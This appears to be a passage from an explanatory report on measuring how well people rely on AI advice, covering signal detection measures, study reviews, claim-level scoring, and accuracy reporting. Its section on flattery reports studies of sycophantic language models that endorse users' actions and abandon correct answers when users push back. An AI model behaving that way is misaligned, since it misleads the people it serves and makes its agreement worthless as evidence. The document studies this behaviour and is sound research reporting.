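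Anna and Ben differ in how well they tell right advice from wrong, and signal detection theory provides a measure of exactly that. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Here, the thing to detect is right advice. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts, counting only cases in which the system contradicted her. In a yes/no task, H is the same as relative AI reliance and F is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Then:

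sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.04 and 28% becomes −0.58. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Bias, her general inclination, is negative if she leans towards accepting advice and positive if she leans towards rejecting it.

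| Measure | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% |
| Switch rate | 65% | 65% |
| Over-reliance (traditional view) | 79% | 57% |
| Under-reliance (traditional view) | 10% | 4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 1.6 |
| Bias | −0.39 | −0.23 |

Ben's bias is closer to zero than Anna's even though he accepts as much advice as she does. About two thirds of the advice that contradicts them is right, so someone who can tell when advice is right will accept a lot of it, even with no general inclination to accept advice.

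We can also use sensitivity and bias to work out how much Ben and Anna could improve. Ben's sensitivity is 1.6, and the best bias for that sensitivity in these 1,000 cases is −0.38. Moving to it would give him fewer than one extra right answer, so telling him to trust the system more would barely help. Anna's sensitivity is zero, so she can do no better than accept everything unless she learns to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

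The formulas assume that the evidence for right advice and the evidence for wrong advice vary equally around their averages, which is hard to check with a few dozen cases. They also fail if someone accepts all or none of the right (or wrong) advice, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of accepted cases and the number of rejected cases before calculating the shares.

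*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases when it contradicted them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases when it contradicted them and was wrong. These averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a bias of about +0.6, meaning they mostly kept their original answers.

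Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the advice, decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements when it was right and against it in 47% when it was wrong. Final answers were 4.45 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary advice, but the procedure required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of all cases, depending on the dataset.

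The paper attributes the weaker result of ordinary advice to both poor discrimination and reluctance to take advice, but its averages suggest that the cause is mostly reluctance. The second person's choices correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.5, hardly better than 0.4, but a bias of −0.3 instead of +0.6. This calculation is rough because averages over ten datasets can hide large differences between them.

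### What researchers have measured

For their review, Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for studies published since 2018 and found 729 results. They kept full, peer-reviewed papers that studied people making decisions with AI help and reported at least one behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, including over- and under-reliance. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. That left 22 papers, most from 2023 to 2025.

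Sixteen papers reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance, and 9 reported relative self-reliance. Under-reliance, agreement and switching were each reported in 8 papers. Five of the 13 papers on over-reliance did not report under-reliance as such. This is a serious gap because anything that makes people reject more advice will reduce over-reliance, even if it makes their decisions worse.

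Interventions such as explanations or prompts to think improved appropriate reliance in 7 of these studies, reduced it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6, according to Raees and Papangelis's classification. The counts don't measure the size of the effects, and the studies did not all measure the same thing, so the share of positive results is not a reliable estimate of how often interventions work.

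The choice of participants and systems is a further limitation. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online, and seven studies used a simulated system. Researchers can decide when a simulated system errs, which makes the measures easy to calculate, but its errors may be quite unlike those of a real product. A hospital can use the same methods, but it should not expect its radiologists to score like novices judging hotel reviews.

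*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of clinical decision support focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy, and so miss other ways it can help clinicians. For example, if an aid lets a doctor reach the same diagnosis in half the time, none of the measures in the table above will change.

### When the first answer changes the final one

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice can change how they respond to it. A doctor who has just committed to a diagnosis may defend it, but working it out may also make her better at judging the advice. In ordinary work, many aids show their answer together with the case, so a study that makes doctors answer first measures how they would behave with a different kind of aid.

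Campagner and colleagues measure how strongly people stick to their first answers. They divide the odds that a person keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice by the odds that the person corrects it, with both odds calculated over all cases. Anna's ratio is 0.5, because she corrects herself more often than not. Across their four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, the ratio reached 6.94 for MRI scans. The clinicians may have been sure of themselves, with or without good reason, so the ratio does not show that asking for a first answer made them stick to it.

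The order of work seems to affect accuracy differently across tasks. Cabitza and Campagner compared protocols for combining doctors with AI and found that the traditional one was most accurate only for ECGs, at 82%. Other protocols did better for MRI scans, X-rays and endoscopy.

One way around the problem is to separate the two answers in time. In one of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips without advice, then diagnosed them again with advice at least two weeks later. The delay made them less likely to remember their first answers, and so less likely to defend them. But a doctor may also change her mind between two readings for no particular reason, which would look like an effect of the advice. Showing some cases twice without advice reveals how often this happens.

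Researchers can also estimate how often people accept advice by showing it to some people and not to others. Suppose 40% of unaided doctors disagree with the system about a scan, but only 25% of doctors who see its answer do. The estimated acceptance rate is (40 − 25)/40, or about 38%. Berger and colleagues used this method for the four datasets that had no initial answers from the people who saw the advice. The estimate applies to a group and can't show which individuals are good at choosing when to accept advice. It also depends on how researchers treat cases where every unaided person already agreed with the system, so nobody could have switched. Berger and colleagues recorded an acceptance rate of zero for these cases, which makes people look more stubborn than they were.

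A department could also use both procedures, randomly assigning doctors either to answer before seeing the advice or to see it immediately. If final accuracy is about the same in both groups, asking for an initial answer probably did little harm.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All the measures that separate good reliance from bad require the correct answer for each case, and these answers are seldom missing at random. Suppose a doctor suspects skin cancer and the aid classifies the spot as harmless. If she rejects the advice, she orders a biopsy, which shows who was right. If she accepts it, the patient goes home and may never have a biopsy. Her records will then contain outcomes mainly for the advice she rejected, so she can't calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures from them.

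Independent experts could review a random sample of the missing cases without seeing the doctor's answers or the system's. They will make mistakes too, but these won't depend on what the doctor decided. If they can't review the cases, an evaluator can report a range. For example, if a doctor resolved 30 of 40 disagreements correctly and the outcome of another 10 is unknown, she resolved between 60% and 80% of the 50 correctly.

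Some questions have no single right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and cites earlier work in which inconsistent AI advice still influenced people's moral judgements. Researchers can measure switching on such questions, but they have no basis for calling the switches appropriate.

Uncertain answers raise a similar difficulty. One dataset that Berger and colleagues used contains ChatGPT 3.5's answers on whether 40 political headlines, half of them true, were accurate. It identified 90% of the false headlines, but answered "unsure" for 65% of the true ones and called another 20% of them false. Following the original researchers, Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as wrong, which gives an accuracy of 52%. When ChatGPT gave a definite answer, it was right at least 78% of the time. Counting "unsure" as wrong also affects the readers'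 scores. A reader who believes a true headline after ChatGPT answers "unsure" appears to have resisted bad advice, although she received no real advice.

Converting a scale to a yes or no also creates errors. With a cutoff of 50%, a dermatologist who moves from 49% to 51% counts as having switched, but one who moves from 5% to 49% does not. It is better to keep the original percentages and calculate the weight of advice alongside the other measures.

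### Luck that looks like skill

Anna would get the same relative AI reliance, 0.65, by accepting advice at random 65% of the time. In a yes/no task, anyone who accepts advice at any constant rate has a relative AI reliance and a relative self-reliance that add up to 1. Adding the two scores and subtracting 1 is therefore a quick test of skill. Anna gets 0 and Ben gets 0.57.

Campagner and colleagues correct for chance with a more general formula:

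corrected score = 1 − (1 − observed score) / (1 − score expected by chance)

The correction for chance can be applied to the share of disagreements a person resolves correctly, which is 54% for Anna and 80% for Ben. Someone who accepted 65% of the advice at random would also resolve 54% correctly, so Anna's corrected score is 0 and Ben's is about 0.57, the same as in the quick test.

People can also raise their overall score by accepting more advice when most of it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

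When there are few cases, someone can look like an expert by chance. A doctor who settles ten disagreements with the AI by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right, so in a department of 20 doctors who all did this, one would probably look excellent. A workplace would need to work out how many cases it needs when designing live monitoring, but ten are too few to rank anybody.

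### Answers that contain many claims

Most of these measures assume that a person accepts or rejects an answer as a whole. But a language model may write a page on treating a patient in which the diagnosis is right, the dose is wrong and the advice on diet cannot be verified. Raees and Papangelis call measures of appropriate reliance on generative AI "highly underexplored", and there is no standard method for scoring a person's acceptance of each claim.

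Two recent studies partly measure selective reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared a single recommendation based on several kinds of data with separate recommendations for each kind, and scored decisions separately for right and wrong advice. When the advice was split, people correctly overrode wrong advice measurably less often, so presenting an answer in parts does not by itself make people more critical. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recorded separately whether participants followed the AI's recommendation, used its explanation and used the underlying evidence. Participants who said they relied more on the system used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often. Recording only whether people followed the recommendation would miss this difference.

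The three-answer procedure can be extended to long answers as follows.

1. Split the answer into statements that can each be true or false independently. "Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for a week" contains a choice of drug, a dose, a frequency and a duration. Two people should do this separately and settle their differences, because the number of claims affects every percentage that follows.

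2. Have someone who doesn't know what the user decided mark each claim as right, wrong or impossible to verify. Mark the claims that could change the decision as well, and score them separately. Otherwise, nine correct remarks about diet will make up for a dangerous dose.

3. Before showing the answer, ask the user what she would do and why, and note which of the claims she already accepts or rejects. She will have no view on many of them. Asking about each one in advance would give away much of the answer, so it is better to ask open questions.

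4. Afterwards, ask her to accept, reject or set aside for checking each important claim. A claim that she leaves unchanged in a report is weak evidence of acceptance, since she may not have read it.

For the claims on which she had a view, the evaluator can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance as before. These measures don't apply to the rest, because she was neither right nor wrong at the start. The evaluator can still calculate a sensitivity from the shares of right and wrong claims she accepts, but should report it separately because these cases include no disagreements with the AI.

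Suppose a doctor reads 50 answers, each with nine right claims and one wrong one, and has no prior view on any of them. She accepts 440 of the 450 right claims and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. She has handled 90% of the claims correctly, the same share as if she had accepted everything, and has let through 80% of the errors. She rejects only 20 claims, but half of those are wrong, compared with a tenth of all claims, so she can recognise some errors. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.2.

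Scoring whole answers would have hidden all of this. Every answer contained an error, so all 50 would have counted as wrong advice. A doctor who corrected the error and used the other nine claims would have looked as over-reliant as one who copied the whole answer.

The 500 claims provide less evidence than 500 separate cases would. If the model mistakes one disease for another, the drug, the dose and the follow-up may all be wrong for the same reason, and a doctor who spots the mistake will reject all three. The margin of error should therefore be based on the 50 answers. One way to estimate it is to repeatedly draw whole answers at random from the 50 and recalculate the scores each time.

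## How people decide which claims to accept

Ben accepts 85% of the right advice that contradicts him and 28% of the wrong advice, so he must be noticing something that differs between the two. He can't see directly whether a claim is correct, so he infers how likely it is to be right from cues such as a blurred image, a firm tone or a mismatch with the patient's history.

A cue's validity is how much more often claims are right when the cue is present than when it is absent. Its weight is how much more often a person accepts claims when the cue is present than when it is absent. People select claims well when they give the most weight to the most valid cues.

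In the 340 cases where the system contradicts Ben, suppose the image is sharp in 176 of the 220 cases the system gets right and in 36 of the 120 it gets wrong. The system is then right 83% of the time when the image is sharp and 34% of the time when it is not, so image sharpness has a validity of 49 percentage points as a cue. A doctor who accepted contradicting advice only when the image was sharp would get 840 of the 1,000 cases right, compared with 800 for the system alone. Now suppose the system uses firm wording for 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A doctor who accepted contradicting advice only when the wording was firm would get 780 cases right, 20 fewer than by accepting all the system's advice.

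| Cue | How well it tracks correctness | Weight people give it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in one's own, different answer | Well, for people who are right more often when they feel sure | Considerable |
| The system's agreement with one's confident views | Well, if the person is usually right and the system errs for other reasons | Considerable when outcomes are unknown |
| Fluent, expert-sounding text | Probably poorly for language models | Probably high, but hardly measured |
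| Approval of the user | Poorly | Enough to affect trust ratings |
| The result of an independent check | Very well | None if nobody checks |

### Confidence in one's own answer

Feeling sure of a different answer is a reason to reject a system's claim only if that feeling is a better guide than the system. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) built this comparison into a decision aid. The aid approximated how a person makes decisions, let the person edit the resulting rules, and used them to estimate how likely that person was to be right in a given case. The study tested three ways of using this estimate alongside the AI's likelihood of being right. These methods led to more appropriate trust than the usual method, which relies on the AI's confidence alone.

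People who overrate themselves start with a wrong idea of how they compare with the AI. In the 2023 experiment reported in *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions with help from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. After the first six questions, the researchers compared each person's estimate of their own score with their actual score.

| Estimate of own score | Accuracy | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
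| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Exact | 61% | 53% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The paper concludes that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance, but the causation could also run the other way. The AI was more accurate than the average participant, so people who ignored it tended to score lower, and a lower score makes any given self-estimate more likely to be too high. The paper used the same six questions to identify overestimators and to measure each group's performance.

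Some participants then had a tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained their mistakes. On the next six questions, the accuracy of those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, while the accuracy of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suspect that the second group began to feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean may explain much of both changes, because the first group was selected partly for bad luck and the second partly for good luck, so their scores would tend to move in these directions even without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on the later questions. It is too early to conclude that correcting people's opinion of themselves makes them better at selecting advice.

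### Agreement when outcomes are unknown

A person who never learns which answers were right can still notice how often the system agrees with her. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use this agreement as a substitute for a track record. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. People in a pilot study had felt sure of their answers to the first 20 cases, although the majority answer was wrong in six of them.

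Three groups saw different models, which agreed with the majority's answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. The researchers chose the disagreements so that every model was right exactly 70% of the time. Agreement was therefore unrelated to accuracy. Everyone then saw identical advice on ten harder cases. People whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answers more often than those whose model had agreed least, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate and competent.

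In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. This figure affected how much participants relied on the model, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a detectable effect of its own. But participants could not tell from the figure which of the next ten answers were wrong.

Agreement with one's own judgment is a reasonable sign that an aid is accurate. Suppose a radiologist is right in 80% of yes/no cases and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. She will agree with a 90%-accurate aid in 74% of cases (both right in 72%, both wrong in 2%) and with a 60%-accurate aid in 56%, so the better aid agrees with her more often. But if she assumes that she is always right, she will take 74% to be the first aid's accuracy and underrate it by 16 points. She will also think an aid that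 makes exactly the same errors as she does is perfect, because it never disagrees with her.

### Fluent text

Expert-sounding language is a reasonable cue for trusting a person's claim, because it usually takes years of training to write like a cardiologist. The cue is much less valid when the writer is a language model, which can write like a cardiologist about a drug that does not exist. Readers may still give it the weight they learned to give it with colleagues.

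*Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fluent and persuasive answers may strengthen authority bias, the habit of deferring to sources that seem confident or authoritative. The idea is plausible, but the paper is a proposal for a research workshop and has no data on it. Wording that expresses certainty is a separate cue, because developers can try to make it match how often the model is right.

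### Flattery

Agreement is informative only if the system would have disagreed with a wrong answer. Many language models are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users, flatter them or approve of what they have done. If a radiologist is right in 80% of cases and an assistant in 90%, and they answer independently, they are right 97% of the time when they agree. If the assistant instead sees her answer first and switches to it in half the cases where it would have disagreed, their shared answers are right only 87% of the time. If it always switched, its agreement would add no information, and she would still have an 80% chance of being right.

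Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or disapproved. Compared with people whose assistant disapproved, those whose assistant took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, and rated the assistant 8% to 9% higher on trust. According to the 2025 preprint, people described the two versions as objective about equally often.

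Some of the difference in trust may have come from people losing trust in an assistant that condemned them. The disapproving version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and there was no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the extra trust came from flattery.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version had no such instructions. All four were about equally accurate on general knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

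The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Average trust was 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Trust in the sycophantic versions did not differ reliably from trust in the ordinary one. So people penalised the version that kept most of its correct answers under pressure, but not one that abandoned nearly all of them. They could not see this difference in accuracy, because the policy questions had no right answers. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed cold, and the study can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement.

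Talking to a sycophantic AI can still improve people's decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made a decision, either after chatting with an AI or without doing so. The AI was sycophantic by the study's measure, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further toward their initial leanings.

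Instructions to be more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect and made the AI less useful and enjoyable to participants. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary AI provided enough new information to outweigh its flattery. This may explain why their results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues. In a personal quarrel, the assistant has only the user's account, which leaves out some of the other side's facts, so an assistant that agrees with her has little to add.

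People can recognise flattery when it is obvious and they are asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. Few people seem to draw conclusions about trust unprompted. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found complaints about trust in only about 1.3% of the user discussions it examined.

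A doctor can avoid part of the problem by writing down her own answer where the assistant can't see it and then asking a neutral question. If the assistant agrees with her, it at least hasn't copied her answer.

### Experts and novices

An expert may have valid cues that a novice lacks. For example, a radiologist knows what an old scar looks like, and that a particular scanner leaves a shadow near the collarbone. She will reject more of the AI's wrong advice, without rejecting much more of its right advice, if she uses this knowledge to judge each claim. But if her training only makes her more confident in her own answers, she will reject more of both.

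The acceptance rate alone can't show which of these has happened, just as it couldn't distinguish Anna from Ben. A manager who noticed only that specialists "resist the AI" might send both kinds to the same training course.

There is little direct evidence about which kind of specialist is more common. *Knowing About Knowing* cites research by Logg and colleagues in which experts discounted algorithmic advice more than laypeople did. That could be sensible, because someone who is right 90% of the time has less to gain than a layperson does from an aid that is right 80% of the time. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, so they can't show which kind of specialist is more common.

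Domain knowledge should help most when the expert has information the system lacks, or can quickly test a claim against something she knows well. It should help least when she and the system interpret the same evidence in the same way. It is therefore better to measure how often a person accepts right and wrong advice than to rely on her years in the job.

### A bias towards machines, or a saving of effort

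Over-reliance has two common explanations. One is that people are biased towards machines and think automated advice is better than it is. The other is that they know some of the advice is wrong but find checking it too much trouble. Skipping a check can be reasonable, because some checks take more effort than they are likely to save.

Pareek and colleagues describe mental shortcuts both as systematic departures from rational judgement and as a normal result of limited time, attention and memory. They note that researchers have documented more than 180 cognitive biases. With so many, one can find a name for almost any mistake, but one can't predict from the name when people will make that mistake again.

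A general bias towards machines does not explain some of the evidence well. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected most of the correct AI advice that contradicted them. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people identical replies about a conflict, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The AI label reduced people's trust in the replies but did not change how much flattery affected their judgement. If people had favoured machines, the label should have increased both trust and influence. Such a bias may still exist in some people, since participants who thought the adviser more objective were more easily swayed by its flattery.

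Other findings fit better with the idea that people are saving effort. Lu and Yin's participants judged a model by how often it agreed with them when they had no other information, and stopped when the researchers simply told them its accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters read résumés less carefully when they had a better AI, and this hurt their decisions. People can misjudge how much checking is worthwhile without having any special faith in machines.

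None of these experiments varied the effort needed to check a claim, which would be the most direct test of why people accept wrong ones. If people accept fewer wrong claims when a check takes ten seconds instead of five minutes, or when errors have worse consequences for them, effort is a large part of the explanation and they need easier checks. If they still accept wrong claims, and expect 95 right answers in 100 from an aid that gives 80, they overestimate the aid's accuracy and need to see its record.

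### Finding out which cues a group follows

A good first step is to interview users, showing each one five claims they recently accepted and five they rejected, and asking what made the difference. The answers suggest possible cues, but they are weak evidence of how much each cue matters, because people may not know what influenced them. For example, few would say that they accepted a claim because the assistant had praised them.

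The log can then show whether the group's decisions follow these cues. Somebody who can't see the users' decisions or the correct answers marks whether each cue is present in each claim. In a hypothetical log of 400 claims, of which 316 are right and 300 were accepted, two cues might look like this:

| Cue | Claims | Right | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical language | 200 | 80% | 90% |
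| No technical language | 200 | 78% | 60% |
| Fits the laboratory results | 250 | 90% | 78% |
| Does not fit them | 150 | 61% | 70% |

Technical language has a validity of 2 points and a weight of 30, while fit with the laboratory results has a validity of 29 points and a weight of only 8. These people are paying attention to the wrong thing, and telling them to be more sceptical in general would not correct that. With 200 claims in each group, both figures for technical language have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so its true validity could be zero, but its weight is well above zero.

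Cues often occur together. If the assistant uses more technical language about common diseases, users may be accepting those claims because they know the diseases rather than because of the wording. The evaluator should compare claims about the same disease or, with a large log, use a regression that estimates each cue's effect with the others held constant. A small experiment is more convincing. The evaluator can show half the users a claim in technical language and the other half the same claim in plain words, using old cases so that no patient is at risk. Any reliable difference in acceptance must come from the wording.

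Evaluators can test for flattery by asking the assistant the same questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user saying she favours a wrong answer. If the assistant gives up correct answers in the second version, its agreement is a poor cue to whether an answer is right for users who state their view first. Evaluators can count those users from the log.

Finally, the evaluator should pick some claims that users accepted without checking and ask them how likely they thought each claim was to be wrong and how long a check would have taken. If the aid errs one time in five, a user who answers "almost never" expects too few errors. But if she answers "maybe one in five, but I had thirty more to read," she already knows the error rate, and her manager should look at her workload.

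## Setting the right expectations of a particular system

Suppose a hospital buys a decision aid that is right in 90% of cases. It is right in 97% of routine cases, which make up four fifths of the work, but in only 62% of unusual ones. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will expect a 10% error rate in both kinds of case, although the actual rates are 3% in routine cases and 38% in unusual ones.

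In 1,000 cases, the aid makes 24 errors among the 800 routine ones and 76 among the 200 unusual ones. If the doctor has time to check 200 answers thoroughly, she will catch about 20 errors by checking at random and 76 by checking the unusual cases. She can also use the breakdown to decide when to prefer her own judgement. Suppose she is right in 93% of routine cases and 75% of unusual ones, or 89.4% overall. Judging by overall accuracy alone, she would always follow the aid and be right 90% of the time. If she follows it only in routine cases, she will be right 92.6% of the time.

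Users have to be able to recognise the categories before they know the answer. "Unusual" is too vague, but "patients under 16" or "previous chest surgery" would work. Accuracy figures for small categories should also include the number of cases. If the 62% comes from 31 right answers in 50 cases, the true figure could be from about 48% to 74%.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People respond to a model's stated accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Some were told nothing about its accuracy, and others were told it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions. People who were told 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. Halfway through,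 participants learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%. After that, the stated accuracy still affected how often they switched, but it explained 1.4% of the variation, down from 6.1%.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 100% or 55% of the first 20 cases right. After the perfect score, people still followed a model described as 90% accurate more often than one described as 60% accurate, but after the poor score there was no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between the stated accuracies (50% and 90%). The observed score affected reliance whatever the stated accuracy, and the stated accuracy now mattered even after a poor score.

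Twenty cases can be enough to justify abandoning a stated accuracy figure, depending on the result. An aid that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the claim. It will get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 sets of 20 cases, so people who saw a score of 55% had good reason to disregard the stated 90%.

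Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that whether people followed a model depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence in individual predictions. They warn that people may rely too heavily on accuracy seen in a few trials. A department can reduce this risk by combining its own cases with the supplier's. If the aid got 450 of 500 cases right in the supplier's test and 16 of 20 in its first week, the combined record is 466 of 520, still about 90%. If the supplier tested it on very different patients, the department should give its own cases more weight.

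An accuracy figure may also raise trust simply by being shown. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a machine's judgements of hotel reviews more when they were told its accuracy, even if that was 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed most of this effect, so "right in 31 of 50 cases" may be safer wording than "62% accurate". But the effect is not consistent across studies. Yin and colleagues' participants treated a model with a stated accuracy of 60% much like one with no figure, and *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust.

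People in all these experiments were given one overall accuracy figure, so the argument for reporting accuracy by case type rests on the arithmetic above, not on a trial comparing the two kinds of report.

### Practice with feedback

Practice lets users judge a system's accuracy for themselves if they find out which answers were right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of a participant's first four conversations. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation later followed the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so the wrong assistant was at least as persuasive. Reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, rather than grow as they saw successes.

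Four conversations were enough to show that one assistant was always wrong, but they revealed much less about another that was right half the time. Only one of four statistical comparisons between that second assistant and the other two showed a significant difference. Real products usually differ by less than this, so the practice cases need careful selection. A session with ten routine and ten unusual cases would show users where the hospital's aid is weak. The aid will get only about 80% of this mixture right, so users should also be told that unusual cases are rarer in daily work.

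*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which feedback can fail: the user's stated belief doesn't change, it changes too little, or it changes while her reliance stays the same. More cases might help with the first two. If her belief changes but her reliance doesn't, the trainer should look for another cause, such as lack of time or a rule requiring her to follow the aid.

### Telling users about limitations

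In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning before use improves trust calibration. They asked 418 British adults to rate an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. With each image, participants saw the AI's estimate of how likely melanoma was, how similar the image was to the training data, and which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, everyone learned the system's overall accuracy. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident ones, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

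Showing examples of confident rather than unconfident predictions made no difference. The warning about limitations had some effect on ratings of single predictions, mainly compared with the group that saw no examples. It had no reliable effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers controlled for existing differences between the groups.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had heard beforehand. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust ratings and the AI's actual performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this difference comes from the measure. If everyone gave an average rating of 70 out of 100, people who saw the AI get 70% of cases right would appear perfectly calibrated and people who saw it get 50% right would appear 20 points off, even if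 nobody had noticed any difference in accuracy. In the unadjusted ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, so their influence was fairly similar.

Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, as Jones and colleagues' results would suggest, because they never learned which predictions were right. The warning that the AI was fragile was also hard to use, because participants couldn't tell from it which of the 15 predictions were affected. A warning such as "Often wrong on blurred images, so take another one" would give people something to do.

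### When a new version arrives

An update can invalidate what users have learned about when to overrule an aid. Suppose the hospital's supplier releases a new version and the department runs it on the same 1,000 cases.

| Case type | Cases | Old version right | New version right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 800 | 776 (97%) | 740 (92.5%) |
| Unusual | 200 | 124 (62%) | 184 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 924 (92.4%) |

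The doctor has learned to accept routine answers and check all the unusual ones. This habit left 24 errors with the old version and leaves 60 with the new one. The aid itself has improved, but most of its errors are now in cases she doesn't check.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, observed this effect in an online game. Players decided whether to accept an AI's judgement of whether an object was defective. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing. At first the AI was right 80% of the time and made its errors on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it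 moved the errors to other objects, they did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn when to accept the AI's answers.

An outdated rule can cost a player most of her earnings. A player who knew exactly where the old version failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all the new version's errors fell on objects for which she had learned to accept the AI's answer, the same rule would earn her only 0.2 cents. Players also found it easier to learn where the AI failed when its errors depended on few features and were not random, which is a reason to keep the categories in an accuracy record simple.

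Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, death in hospital and unpaid loans, and the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can raise the score by penalising new errors during training, and up to a point this reduces accuracy only slightly.

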